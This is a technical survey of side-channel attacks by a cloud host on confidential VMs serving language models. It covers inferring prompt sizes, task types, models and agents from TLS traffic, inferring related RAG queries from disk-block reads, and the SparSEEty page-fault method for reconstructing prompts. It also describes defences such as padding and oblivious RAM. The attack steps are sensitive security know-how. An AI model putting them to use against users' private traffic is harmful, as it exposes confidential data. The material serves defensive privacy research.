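
The host measures a prompt by adding up the lengths of the TLS records that carry it and subtracting 17 bytes for each record. The result is the size of the prompt plus some headers and settings, which hardly vary in length between requests. A typed question usually takes tens or hundreds of bytes, and a pasted contract takes tens of thousands.

Attached files can be more revealing. If an application uploads each file in a separate request, the host learns the file's size almost exactly and can compare it with the sizes of files it already has. Applications that encode attachments as base64 add a third to the size, so a 300,000-byte PDF becomes a 400,000-byte upload. For a large file, a match would strongly suggest but not prove that the two files are the same.

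An observer can also partly infer the task from upload size. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, by Shahrooz Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier given only the encrypted requests chose the right one of six prompt categories 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Summarisation requests were probably the easiest to recognise, because they contain the text to be summarised. Their median size was 1,388 bytes, while the medians of the other five categories were between 78 and 283 bytes. This signal is fragile, since a user can make a prompt longer or shorter without changing the task.

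The host can guess the type of task from the size of the upload and the length of the answer. A long upload with a short answer suggests a summary or a classification, while a short upload with a long answer suggests an essay or code. People need time to read and type, so a pause of a few milliseconds before the client's next request points to a program, and a pause of half a minute points to a person.

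### A chat that resends its history

Many model APIs do not remember conversations. The client instead sends the whole conversation again with every new message, so each upload contains all the earlier messages and answers. Suppose the headers, settings and first JSON wrapper take up 500 bytes, and a user has this conversation (all sizes in bytes):

| Turn | New message | Answer | Total upload | Growth in upload |
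|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1,500 | 620 | – |
| 2 | 80 | 900 | 2,263 | 1,643 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 700 | 5,626 | 3,363 |

Each new turn adds the previous answer, the new message and a JSON wrapper around each. In a common format the two wrappers take up 63 bytes, so

growth = previous answer + new message + 63

At turn 2, the host subtracts 63 from 1,643 and learns that the first answer and the second message total 1,580 bytes. If it has measured the outgoing first answer, it can calculate that the second message was 80 bytes. At turn 3, the same subtraction gives 2,400 bytes, so the user probably pasted something in.

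Resending the conversation history can also defeat padding. If the server pads its answers but the client does not pad its requests, the next upload contains the previous answer at its true length. When the user's next message is only "yes" or "go on", the host can infer the answer's length to within a few bytes from the growth in upload size.

When the client resends the conversation history with each message, the uploads grow, so the host can count turns. A drop to the starting size marks a new conversation. Upload sizes might also help the host link turns behind a gateway that merges users' connections, because a request slightly larger than an earlier upload plus its answer probably continues the same conversation. These inferences are based on how the APIs work, and nobody appears to have tested them on real traffic. They fail if the service stores the history inside the guest, because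 the client then uploads only the new message.

### When the length of an answer gives away the result

For some tasks, the number of tokens in the answer depends directly on the information the user wants to keep private. *Time Will Tell*, by Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie of the University of Toronto, shows this for translation and classification.

#### The language of a translation

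Tokenizers represent some languages much less efficiently than others. On Tower, a translation model based on Llama 2, Korean takes about twice as many tokens as other languages. The Toronto team therefore computed two ratios for each translation:

token density = bytes in the output / tokens in the output

length ratio = bytes in the output / bytes in the input

The researchers profiled each target language by requesting translations of 1,000 sentences. To attack a user, they collected up to 50 requests for the same language pair and looked for the best-matching profile. With English as the source and 50 requests, they identified the target language with an average precision of 82.5% on Tower, 77.3% on M2M100 and 80.6% on MBart50. Each model had about ten candidate languages, so guessing would have been right about a tenth of the time.

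On Tower, the attack identified Chinese, Russian and Korean every time but often confused related languages such as Spanish and Italian. Its average precision on Tower rose from 48% with one observed request to 66.3% with ten and 76.5% with thirty.

The first experiments assumed an attacker who could count the tokens exactly, as a host often can when the server streams them. The team then switched streaming off and estimated the count from the response time, which works because each token takes about the same time to generate. With the client in Ohio and the server in Oregon, average precision was almost unchanged, at 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3% for the three models. However, the server handled only one request at a time, which gives much cleaner timing than a busy service would.

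#### The outcome of a classification

Companies also use language models to sort texts into categories and explain each decision. For example, an insurer might have a model recommend whether to accept a claim. If the model tends to write longer explanations for rejections, the host can use the length of the answer to guess the decision.

The Toronto team tested 12 tasks that each had two possible outcomes. For every task, they classified 200 texts themselves and fitted a threshold on the number of output tokens, adjusted for the length of the input. They then guessed the outcome for a new text by whether the answer's token count was above or below the threshold.

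The results depended heavily on the few sample classifications and explanations that developers often include in a prompt to show the model what they want. When the sample explanations were equally long for both outcomes, the guesses on Gemma2-9B had an average precision of 63% to 67%, compared with 50% for chance. When the outcome that already tended to get longer explanations also had longer samples, precision rose by about 15 percentage points. In a smaller test of five tasks with such uneven samples, it reached 86.9% for GPT-4o and 93.1% for GPT-4o mini. These are close to worst cases. On one of the 12 tasks, the attack did no better than chance.

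When the team had to estimate GPT-4o's token counts from response times over the internet, precision fell to 74.7%. Most of the timing noise seems to have come from OpenAI's servers, where the time per token varied by more than a factor of two. Network delay varied by only about 30%, so recording times at the host would remove only the smaller source of noise. The team partly corrected for the server noise by sending test requests every minute to measure the load, and a host with an account could do the same.

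Asking the model for a fixed length did not reliably protect against the attack. On three especially revealing tasks, an instruction to write a 60-word explanation cut the attack's precision on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but on Gemma2-9B precision rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

### Identifying the model

The host of a confidential VM often knows which model the VM is running, from the attestation measurement or from public files on the disk. It can learn something new from the traffic if the weights are private, or if the guest runs several models and sends different requests to each. Knowing the model also helps the host choose which topic classifier to use.

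Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for 60,000 interactions. The prompts covered summarisation, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests. The team computed 168 statistics for each interaction, using only packet sizes, directions and times. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on prompts that were not in the training data.

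It named the right model 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With five candidate models the accuracy was 98.5%, and with twenty it was 92.2%. The team also retrained the classifier on one group of statistics at a time, and on everything except that group:

| Statistics | Accuracy with only this group | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
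| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Packet order | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rates | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

#### Why bursts carry most of the signal

A burst here is an unbroken run of data-carrying packets in one direction. The statistics describe the number, size and duration of bursts and the gaps between them.

Total volume is a poor guide to the model because it depends mostly on the question. One server may produce a 100-word answer and then a 1,000-word answer, but the same software cuts both into messages and wraps them in the same way. The bursts preserve these habits, while the totals blur them. Burst statistics also include much of what the other groups measure separately, since a burst's size depends on its packets and its duration depends on their timing. This is why removing packet sizes or timing cost the classifier nothing. (Bursts also had an advantage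 in numbers, with 75 of the 168 statistics.)

Pouryousef and colleagues checked this ranking by estimating how many bits of information each group reveals about the model. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The byte counts of response bursts alone revealed 3.02 bits, and the gaps between response packets revealed 1.68.

Some of this signal may come from the length of the model's name, which many servers include in every event they stream. The smallest response burst was almost exactly the same size whenever a given model answered, and it had eight different sizes across the ten models. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the serving software streams, ends or labels its answers, but name length may be a simpler explanation. The ten names as printed in the paper have exactly eight different lengths, and the two models that the classifier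 confused most often, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, both have names of 20 characters.

This could be a coincidence, and the server may have sent names in another form. But if the explanation is right, the classifier was partly measuring the length of the name, and a provider could remove that signal by leaving the name out.

#### Recognising a model by its pace

Alhazbi and colleagues studied model identification as a way for customers to check that a reseller was really providing the model it advertised. They first ran 16 small open models on one graphics card and found that the average time per token ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 milliseconds for Gemma 2 9B. Most models had a recognisable average and spread, but these were specific to the hardware, since the models ran about ten times slower on a CPU.

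Their measurements also show how much an observer gains by being close to the server:

| Where they measured | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 2.9–9.9 ms | 0.2–1.1 ms |
| Same local network | 3.2–10.3 ms | 5.0–9.4 ms |
| Sweden, with the server in Qatar | 57–176 ms | 101–306 ms |

A host would be in nearly the same position as the observer in the first row if the guest sent each token as soon as it was generated and served one user at a time.

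The team then recorded traffic from ten commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and trained a neural network on 36 statistics of packet sizes and times. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score was 85% on traffic from a different day, 74% on traffic from a different country and 71% through a VPN. Most errors confused models from the same company. All ten models are now old, so the scores are better evidence that the method works than of how easily it would recognise today's services.

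### Recognising the kind of prompt

The benchmark's tests of prompt categories matter more for a host that already knows the model. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and used only the traffic from the answers, so that prompt length could not help. The classifiers chose the right category 67.4% of the time on average. Adding the request traffic did not improve accuracy, which was then 65.1%.

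Timing was the most informative group of statistics on its own, at 55.4%. Packet sizes followed at 49.1%, and total volume reached 37.1%. Code and mathematics answers were the hardest to tell apart, probably because both proceed in structured steps at a similar pace.

The accuracies in the paper's abstract are higher than those in its detailed results, while the number of recorded agent runs is lower:

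| | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Model, out of ten | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Prompt category, out of six | 76.7% | 65.1% with all traffic, 67.4% with answers only |
| Task of a group of agents, out of ten | up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% |
| Recorded runs by groups of agents | 2,838 | 3,970 |

Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain the differences, but the abstract may describe an earlier version of the dataset. The detailed results are safer to use because the paper explains how the team obtained them.

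Even those results may be optimistic for a real service. The benchmark used a closed list of categories with only ten prompts in each. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. Larger models on a production server might produce more or less distinctive traffic, and the benchmark does not show which.

### Agents and their tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task using tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Agents usually produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because each tool has its own delays and kind of output. Using an image generator, for instance, might produce a short text, a delay and then a large burst of data.

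In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which agent someone was using. They chose 50 popular GPTs, the customised assistants in OpenAI's store, and wrote prompts to trigger each one's special functions. Their attack, AgentPrint, divides a traffic recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each direction. A neural network then looks for patterns in these counts, so the attack does not need to distinguish individual tokens.

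AgentPrint identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866 using all the traffic from the user's browser, including visits to websites that the agent had linked to. A host would not see those visits. With only the traffic between the user and OpenAI, the score was 0.824, and it fell to 0.812 when the team added recordings of agents that the attacker was not looking for.

Zhang and colleagues left out agents that used no tools or other special capabilities, which made the task easier. They also discarded short text-only conversations. Among the remaining agents, those that mostly produced plain text were the hardest to tell apart.

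#### From agents to occupations

The same researchers tried to infer simulated users' occupations from the agents they used. The attack chose among about a dozen occupational groups, and its top three guesses included the right one 58.9% of the time across all occupations and 73.9% of the time for occupations where language models are most useful.

The test with real people gives limited support for the attack. The researchers asked 49 participants which agents they would use at work, then simulated the errors an eavesdropper would make in recognising those agents, without recording any of the participants' traffic. The attack's top three guesses included the right occupational group 69.1% of the time. Always guessing the same three groups (managers, technologists, and clerical and service workers) would have been right 67% of the time, because 33 of the 49 participants belonged to them.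 The attack's first guess was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager", so the choice of agents did carry some information about occupation.

#### Groups of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. The benchmark covered groups of two to five agents, all using the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The groups worked on ten kinds of task, including coding, bargaining, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Some groups had a central planner that handed out the work, and in others all the agents could communicate with one another.

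The observer saw only the traffic between the agents and the model. Using all of this traffic, the classifier identified the kind of task 86.0% of the time for groups with a planner and 85.3% for groups without one. Using only one agent's traffic, it was right 78.0% of the time for groups with a planner and 66.5% for groups without one. The single-agent results are relevant to a host that handles only some of a group's requests because a load balancer sends the rest elsewhere.

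Hiding sizes would not be enough to prevent this. Without any statistics based on packet sizes or byte counts, the classifier's accuracy was still 58.7% with a planner and 54.0% without one, compared with 10% for guessing. It could still use how often the agents called the model, in what order and with what pauses. But the classifier depended on knowing how the group was organised. Its accuracy dropped from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other.

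Other work suggests that agents are harder to classify when their tasks resemble each other. *ANT* (2026) presents a dataset of traffic from agents running on users' machines and compares 13 existing methods. The methods often confused scenarios with similar traffic and missed malicious tasks that looked like ordinary work. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, an observer needs to train classifiers for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer.

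If the agent software runs inside the guest, the host also sees the address of every outside service the agent contacts. None of these classifiers used addresses, and the benchmark's researchers deliberately withheld them from theirs. The host could learn a good deal about the task from connections to a court-records database and a citation checker, without any statistical analysis.

### What totals reveal about a tenant's business

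Over weeks or months, a host can also learn about the company that rents the confidential VM. No study appears to have measured how much, so the claims below are inferences from what the host can count.

The operator already knows how many GPUs the tenant rents. From request counts, it can also learn how busy they are, at what hours customers use the service and whether demand is growing. If the tenant charges by the token, the operator can roughly estimate revenue from total output. For example, 1.2 GB of English answer text a day, after subtracting the JSON wrappers, is about 300 million tokens at four bytes each. At $10 per million tokens, that would bring in about $3,000 a day. This estimate could be far off if the tenant gives discounts or offers a free tier.

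When customers connect directly, the host can break these totals down by network address. People in an office often share one address, which hides individual employees but may identify the firm. The operator could see that one customer accounts for half the traffic, or that a law firm's uploads have grown tenfold in the week before a merger. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern that a company could guess at a competitor's projects by watching its use of agents, though they did not test this. Several cloud operators sell AI services that compete with their tenants', which gives them a commercial interest in these figures.

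These totals are easier to collect than any of the fingerprints because they require no training data or classifier. Noise from batching and network delay also has little effect on a full day's request count. If all requests come through a gateway run by someone else, the host can still collect the totals but can't break them down by customer.

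## What disk reads and writes reveal

An observer on the network can record the same packets as the host, but normally only the host can see block I/O, the guest's reads and writes of numbered disk blocks. The host can see the position, length and time of each request and compare them with network traffic. If a burst of disk reads follows a prompt by a few milliseconds, the prompt probably caused the reads.

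Most chat traffic causes few disk reads. An ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token, and servers usually keep those weights in memory. Disk activity can reveal information about a user's request when the request affects which blocks the server accesses, which happens mainly when the server searches a collection of documents.

### Why encryption leaves the pattern visible

dm-crypt hides the contents of blocks but leaves them in place, so the host can recognise a repeated read. Writes reveal slightly more. In its usual mode, AES-XTS, dm-crypt encrypts each 16-byte piece of data with a key and a value that depends on the piece's position on the disk. Writing the same data to the same place twice therefore produces the same ciphertext. A host that keeps old copies can tell which 16-byte pieces of a file changed between two saves, though not what they contain.

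dm-verity, which only detects tampering, leaves both the content and the layout readable. It also makes the guest read blocks of hashes, but their positions follow from the positions of the data, so they tell the host nothing new. Jo and colleagues assumed a disk of this kind for their attack, SparSEEty. They read the partition table and file records from the guest's disk image, then calculated which block held each part of the model.

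The host sees repeated disk accesses mainly when the guest has too little memory to keep its data in the page cache, or when a program bypasses the cache, as some databases do.

### When inference touches the disk

The host can tell a model's approximate size when the guest loads it from disk. The size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so a 14 GB model could have 7 billion parameters at two bytes each or 14 billion at one byte each. The host can measure the size much more precisely than to the nearest gigabyte, and public repositories list exact file sizes, so the host could probably identify a public model even if the guest encrypts its disk with dm-crypt. Other files that the guest reads at start-up would add some error.

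A server that switches between models repeats this leak at every switch. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that tailor a model to a customer or task, can be more revealing. For each square matrix that it modifies, a LoRA adapter, the most common kind, adds

2 × rank × matrix width

numbers. With a rank of 8, a width of 4,096 and two matrices in each of 32 layers, that makes 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB at two bytes each. If the server loads adapters from disk when customers need them, each one has its own block numbers. A host that has once connected an adapter with a customer could recognise that customer's later requests, even if a relay hid the network address.

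Some servers also write a conversation's attention cache to disk when the user pauses, and read it back when the user returns. As with transfers to and from the GPU, the amount of data indicates the length of the conversation. The host can also use the block numbers to link the parts of the conversation before and after the pause. If the guest writes 690 MB on Monday and reads the same blocks on Thursday, someone has probably resumed Monday's conversation. The guest must encrypt this cache to protect its contents. Jo and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructs prompts from cache values given to an untrusted host.

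The guest writes to disk when it saves logs and chats. Linux usually collects writes in memory for some seconds before sending them to the disk, so the host sees only their combined volume. A database often forces each entry to disk immediately, so the host would see a separate write for each message. These separate writes could defeat network padding. If the guest pads an answer before sending it but saves it at its true length, the size of the write reveals that length to within a block or so.

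These leaks follow from how the software works. Nobody appears to have measured them on a confidential VM.

### Two questions that fetch the same blocks

Many AI services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the server finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. It finds them by converting the passages and the question into vectors that represent their meaning, and looking for the passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's.

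Checking every vector would be slow, so servers use an index. A common type is a graph that links each vector to its neighbours. The search starts at a fixed point and repeatedly moves to vectors closer to the question. If the index is on disk, each move causes a read.

Suppose a law firm runs such a service on an encrypted disk. Its search program bypasses the page cache, and three questions produce these reads:

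| Question | Index blocks | Document blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A. Can we dismiss an employee who is on sick leave? | 1000, 1416, 1732 | 52400, 61080, 70312 |
| B. How much notice must we give a worker who is off ill? | 1000, 1416, 1732 | 52400, 61080, 83944 |
| C. When do we have to renew a patent? | 1000, 1208, 1664 | 40128, 47760, 90216 |

The host sees only the block numbers. The searches for questions A and B read seven different blocks in total and have five of them in common, although the questions share few words. The searches for A and C read eleven different blocks in total and have only one in common, the block where every search starts. The host can conclude that A and B are about similar things and that C is about something else.

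The host's operator needs outside information to find out what A and B are about. With an account on the service, the operator could ask about sick leave and see whether the guest reads the same blocks. Without one, the operator might get a known document into the collection, for instance by emailing it to the firm, and watch where the guest writes it. Later reads of those blocks would show that someone had asked about something related to the document.

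On a busy server, reads for several users overlap in time, which makes it harder to tell which question caused which read. A fragmented disk or a large page cache would also make the pattern of reads less clear.

### Attacks on search patterns

Cryptographers have studied this problem for over a decade in encrypted search, where a server finds matching records without being able to read them but still sees which records each query returns. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the results. One attack started with about ten known queries and recovered around 85% of the rest. Two others, IHOP and Jigsaw, recovered nearly all queries using only a public collection of records similar to the private one.

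An attacker who can add documents needs only ten of them to distinguish 1,024 keywords. The attacker numbers the keywords in binary and writes one document for each of the ten binary digits, containing every keyword whose number has a 1 in that position. When someone searches for one of these keywords, the attacker can work out its number from which planted documents the search returns, because each returned document corresponds to a 1.

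Most of this work concerned exact keyword search. The same attacks are harder against search by meaning, because two questions on one topic may return different records, and a planted document may not rank high enough to be returned. Two recent papers address parts of this problem.

In *Found in Translation*, Jia, Wong and Khandelwal (2025) used the memory pages a search accessed to try to infer which vectors it had visited. A page usually holds several vectors, so one page access doesn't identify a vector. The order of accesses helps, because a search moves between linked vectors. They trained a neural network to translate sequences of pages into sequences of vectors, much as a translation program uses context to choose between two meanings of a word. Average accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 99.9% across semantic search, a recommendation system and a medical language model. Jia and colleagues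 left the next step, inferring the question from the vectors, to future work.

They observed memory pages rather than disk blocks. Rathee and colleagues argue that the result also holds for disk accesses because the host sees those at page granularity too.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, inferred the topics of records and queries from the records that searches returned together. Their attack, SAGE, gives each pair of records a similarity score:

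number of searches that returned both / number of searches that returned either

In the paper's small example, five searches of a medical database return records {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. Records 5 and 6 always appear together, so they score 1. Records 1 and 2 score 2/3, and records 4 and 5 score 1/4. The scores suggest two groups, records 1 to 4 and records 5 to 7, but don't show which group is cardiology and which is dermatology.

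SAGE can name the groups using either the approximate share of each topic in the collection or the true topics of a few records. An attacker targeting a hospital might take the shares from public health statistics. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the version that uses known topics labelled 84.3% of records correctly when given the topics of 1%. This version's accuracy on the other three datasets was 64.9%, 47.0% and 27.8%. With only the topic shares, SAGE identified the category of 68.1% of queries on AG News, but its results varied greatly between datasets and between runs.

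SAGE depends on recognising a record when it reappears, which block numbers would often allow. However, Zhang and colleagues gave SAGE lists containing only the search results, whereas a disk trace also includes reads for vectors that the search considered and rejected, and a block may hold several records. An attacker might use the method of Jia and colleagues to turn blocks into vectors and then use SAGE to turn vectors into topics, but no published experiment appears to have combined them. Rathee and colleagues did not run an attack of their own either.

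### How SparSEEty used disk reads

In SparSEEty, Jo and colleagues used disk metadata to help find the model's weights in the guest's memory. They obtained the prompts and answers by watching accesses to that memory, not from the disk metadata alone.

The attack works on servers that skip part of the model's calculation. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units called neurons, and in some models most of them contribute nothing to the result for a typical token. PowerInfer, the server that Jo and colleagues attacked, saves time by not reading the weights of these inactive neurons. Which neurons are active varies from token to token, so the weights PowerInfer reads depend on the text.

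The attack has four steps:

1. From the disk image, the host works out which blocks hold the weights of the neurons it wants to watch.
2. When the guest reads those blocks at start-up, the host blocks access to the shared buffer that receives them. The guest soon tries to copy the data out, which causes a page fault. The host then blocks recently allocated private pages, and the next fault shows where the guest is putting the weights.
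3. While the model is answering a user, the host keeps blocking those private pages. A fault on one of them means that its neuron is active.
4. Later, the attacker runs its own copy of the model. At each position, it ranks the possible tokens by how likely they are to follow the text recovered so far, and picks the first one that activates the observed neurons.

Page faults are precise enough for this because one neuron's weights fill about 8 KiB, or two ordinary pages, in most of the tested models. A few neurons are enough. Distinguishing 32,000 tokens takes at least 15 yes-or-no signals (2¹⁵ is 32,768), and the ranking by likelihood resolves many remaining ambiguities.

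Watching 100 neurons produced reconstructions with BLEU scores above 0.95 on all five models and all five datasets. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and an identical text scores 1. Watching these neurons slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user would be unlikely to notice. Watching every neuron in the first layer would have slowed it by 33% to 114%.

These results are much more accurate than the reconstructions from token lengths, but they depend on an unusual setup. The model ran on ordinary processors inside an Intel TDX guest, each user had a separate guest, and the attacker had a copy of the weights. Two of the five models naturally have few inactive neurons, so Jo and colleagues created more by discarding the smaller half of the activations in each layer. A server that always reads all the weights would not produce this pattern of reads.

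Neither modifying the model with a private LoRA adapter nor moving some neurons to a GPU reliably stopped the attack. With the adapter, scores were still above 0.98 for four of the five models when the host watched 200 neurons. When the server moved the most active half of the neurons to a GPU, where the host couldn't watch them, watching 50 neurons still gave perfect reconstructions for three models, but the score for OPT-6.7B fell to 0.03 even with 400.

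Disk requests alone could leak information about tokens if a server reads weights from disk only when it needs them. Jo and colleagues mention designs that keep weights on disk and read only those of active neurons, so that a large model can run with little memory. The host would then see block reads that depended on each token, without having to cause page faults. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, could leak a coarser pattern if the server kept the subnetworks on disk. Neither possibility appears to have been tested. Frequent disk reads would slow down a commercial service, so this risk is probably greater for cheap, small-scale deployments.

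The other two host-side projects, TDXRay and SNPeek, traced memory accesses and did not need disk requests, so hiding disk accesses would not stop either technique. TDXRay tracked accesses to the table that the program llama.cpp uses to turn text into tokens. It recovered 287 of 500 test questions exactly with Llama 3.2, and 316 with Gemma 3. SNPeek, built by researchers at the German security institute CISPA and Google, could distinguish between lookups in a database designed to keep them private.

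### Keeping everything in memory

The simplest defence is to read all the data at start-up, in a fixed order, and then stop using the disk. The host then learns the total size of the data but nothing about individual questions. The guest has to lock the data in memory so that Linux can't discard it and read it again later. It also has to turn off swapping, which moves memory contents to disk, and avoid writing a log entry to disk for each request.

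For a language model this costs little, because a fast server keeps its weights in memory anyway. A large document index is more expensive. Rathee and colleagues give the example of 20 million vectors, which take up 64 GB in memory, compared with about 2 GB if most of the index is on disk. At the Google Cloud prices they used, $1.20 per gigabyte per month, 64 GB of memory costs about $77. Their disk-based setup, with 4 GB of memory and one unit of SSD storage, costs about $12. (Neither figure includes the processor.)

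A law firm with one index could easily keep it all in memory, but a service with a private index for every user might not have enough memory to do so. For an index of a million vectors, Rathee and colleagues estimate 640 MB of memory per user if everything stays in memory and 8 MB if most of it is on disk. With a million users, that is 640 terabytes compared with 8.

Another option is to leave the data on disk and read all of it for every search. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adapts such a design. The protected program scans the entire database in a fixed order, so the reads don't depend on which records are relevant, and it signs a statement that it scanned every record. At 330 MB per second, the speed of Rathee and colleagues' SSD unit, one scan of a 64 GB index would take more than three minutes. One scan can serve many waiting questions, but the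 method suits small collections better.

### Shuffling blocks and adding false reads

Jo and colleagues suggest placing the model's weights in random order within an encrypted file, so that a host that knows the original file cannot use the order of the blocks to work out which weights they hold. Encrypting the file with dm-crypt alone would not prevent this.

Shuffling the blocks once does not hide repeated reads. In the law firm example, all the numbers in the table would change, but A and B would still share five of them. An operator with an account could also learn the new layout by sending chosen questions. The guest could reshuffle the blocks periodically to limit how long this knowledge stayed useful, but each reshuffle would require rewriting the whole file.

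False reads can make a single search harder to interpret. *PRAG* (2026), a system for private document retrieval, searches extra groups of vectors unrelated to the question and pads each path through the index to a fixed length. Its security definition assumes that an attacker can't tell real paths from false ones. That assumption may weaken over many searches if the false reads are random, because similar questions would repeat the same real reads while the false ones changed.

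### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, hides which block a program is using by moving the block after each use. It works for disks as well as memory. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) introduced one of the simplest versions.

Path ORAM arranges the disk as a binary tree. Each node holds a few encrypted blocks, some real and some dummies that look the same. The guest assigns every real block to a random leaf at the bottom of the tree and records the assignments in a private table. A block can be anywhere on the path from the root to its assigned leaf, or in a small private holding area called the stash.

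To read a block, the guest does the following:

1. It looks up the block's leaf in the table.
2. It reads every node on the path to that leaf and puts the real blocks in the stash.
3. It assigns the block it wanted to a new random leaf.
4. It encrypts the contents again and writes the path back, moving blocks out of the stash where their assigned paths allow and filling the gaps with dummies.

*EHAP-ORAM* (2020), a design for non-volatile memory, describes the same sequence of loading a whole path and then writing it back. The host sees the guest read and rewrite one random path. *Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (2017) explains that the new random leaf provides the security. The next request for the same block follows a path unrelated to the earlier one. If the law firm used Path ORAM, the host could not tell that questions A and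 B had read the same documents.

#### The cost of one access

Take a tree of depth 20 with four blocks per node. A path contains 21 nodes, counting the root, so the guest reads

21 × 4 = 84 blocks

and then writes 84 blocks back. With 4 KiB blocks, it moves 672 KiB to use 4 KiB of data. Question A in the example, which needed six blocks, would require 1,008 block transfers. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one level, or four more blocks in each direction, so the cost grows slowly with the size of the collection.

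ORAM would be impractical for streaming a whole model from disk, since each pass over a 14 GB model would cause over two terabytes of traffic. It is also unnecessary if the model always reads all its weights in the same order, because that order reveals nothing about the user's data. ORAM makes sense only for reads that depend on that data.

The number of separate disk requests also matters, because an SSD can handle only so many per second. Rathee and colleagues compare several designs on both measures. Their formulas give these approximate costs for one access to a store of 20 million blocks:

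| Design | Disk requests | Blocks' worth of data moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ring ORAM | 61 | 73 |
| Path ORAM with three tree levels in each SSD page | 16 | 449 |
| Onyx | 8 | 97 |

Ring ORAM moves less data than Path ORAM by usually reading only one block from each node, but it needs many small requests. Packing several levels of Path ORAM's tree into one SSD page reduces the number of requests but makes the guest read a lot of data it doesn't need. Onyx gives each node eight children instead of two, which makes the tree about a third as deep. It also uses private memory to store the record of each node's contents, so the guest doesn't have to fetch that record from disk.

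Onyx also changes the search. It first explores the graph using small, approximate versions of the vectors, then fetches the full vectors only for the best candidates. Every search makes the same number of accesses, so the amount of disk activity doesn't depend on the question.

Rathee and colleagues tested Onyx on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP enabled. They set it to find an average of 90% of the ten nearest vectors in the index of 20 million. With one virtual processor and one SSD unit, Onyx handled about 70 searches per second at 12 milliseconds each. Compass, an earlier design that they moved inside the protected environment, needed at least four virtual processors and eight SSD units to handle about 50 searches per second at about 160 milliseconds each. Onyx used 171 GB of disk space for the 64 GB index, while Compass used 1,361 GB. ORAM therefore looks practical for document search,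 at least at moderate request rates.

#### What ORAM leaves exposed

With Onyx, the host can still count searches, see when they happen, and tell whether the guest is searching the index or adding to it. Onyx also protects only the index. The guest normally fetches the matching documents afterwards, and if it reads them directly from an ordinary disk, the host sees which document blocks it reads, as in the example. Those reads need an ORAM too, and the guest should fetch the same number of blocks each time so that the host can't pick out long documents.

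ORAM on the disk does not hide how the guest uses its own memory. Rathee and colleagues exclude page-fault and cache attacks from their guarantee. A host that could trace the guest's lookups in the private table of leaf assignments might learn which block the guest was about to access.

ORAM hides a program's memory access pattern, but on some hardware the host can still learn about it from changes in the encrypted memory. SNPeek tested the Path ORAM code from the messaging service Signal on SEV-SNP by trying to distinguish two sequences of lookups. Page accesses alone gave an advantage of only 0.03, barely better than guessing. On the processors tested, however, the host can read the guest's encrypted memory, and the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Also tracking which pieces of ciphertext changed raised the advantage to 0.32, which means guessing correctly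 about 66% of the time. Signal wrote the code for Intel SGX, an older technology that does not have this leak in the same form, so the result does not show a weakness in Signal's own service. AMD plans to close the leak on its Zen 5 processors by hiding the ciphertext from the host.

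## Padding, batching and constant-rate sending

A guest can make its network traffic less informative by adding meaningless bytes, grouping tokens, inserting fake messages or sending on a fixed schedule. To compare the overhead of these methods, consider an answer of 300 tokens, each five bytes long, from a model that generates 50 tokens a second. In the JSON format from the earlier examples, each token makes a 45-byte record. TLS, TCP and IP headers add about 45 bytes to each record, so the unprotected answer takes about 27,000 bytes to send.

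### Random padding

After learning of the token-length attack, Cloudflare added a field named "p" to every event it streams and filled it with a string of random length. In Cloudflare's seven example events, the strings are 2 to 37 characters long. The token " a" is padded with 29 characters and " southern" with only 2, so the record for the two-byte token is 20 bytes longer than the record for the nine-byte one. Customers did not have to change their software.

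The data overhead is small. Including the field's name and punctuation, the seven events grew by 26 bytes on average, which would add about 8 KB to the 300-token answer.

OpenAI added a similar field, "obfuscation", in August 2025. Microsoft copied it for its Azure service in October, and Mistral added a parameter also named "p". According to *Chat*, OpenAI's chat API reference, the field is on by default, and customers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth. OpenAI says the field is meant to "normalize payload sizes", which suggests making all events equally long, while Microsoft describes it as random text of variable length. The difference matters because random lengths hide single tokens much better than they hide whole answers.

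Suppose the padding on each token is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 35 bytes. Its standard deviation is

√((36² − 1) / 12) = 10.4 bytes

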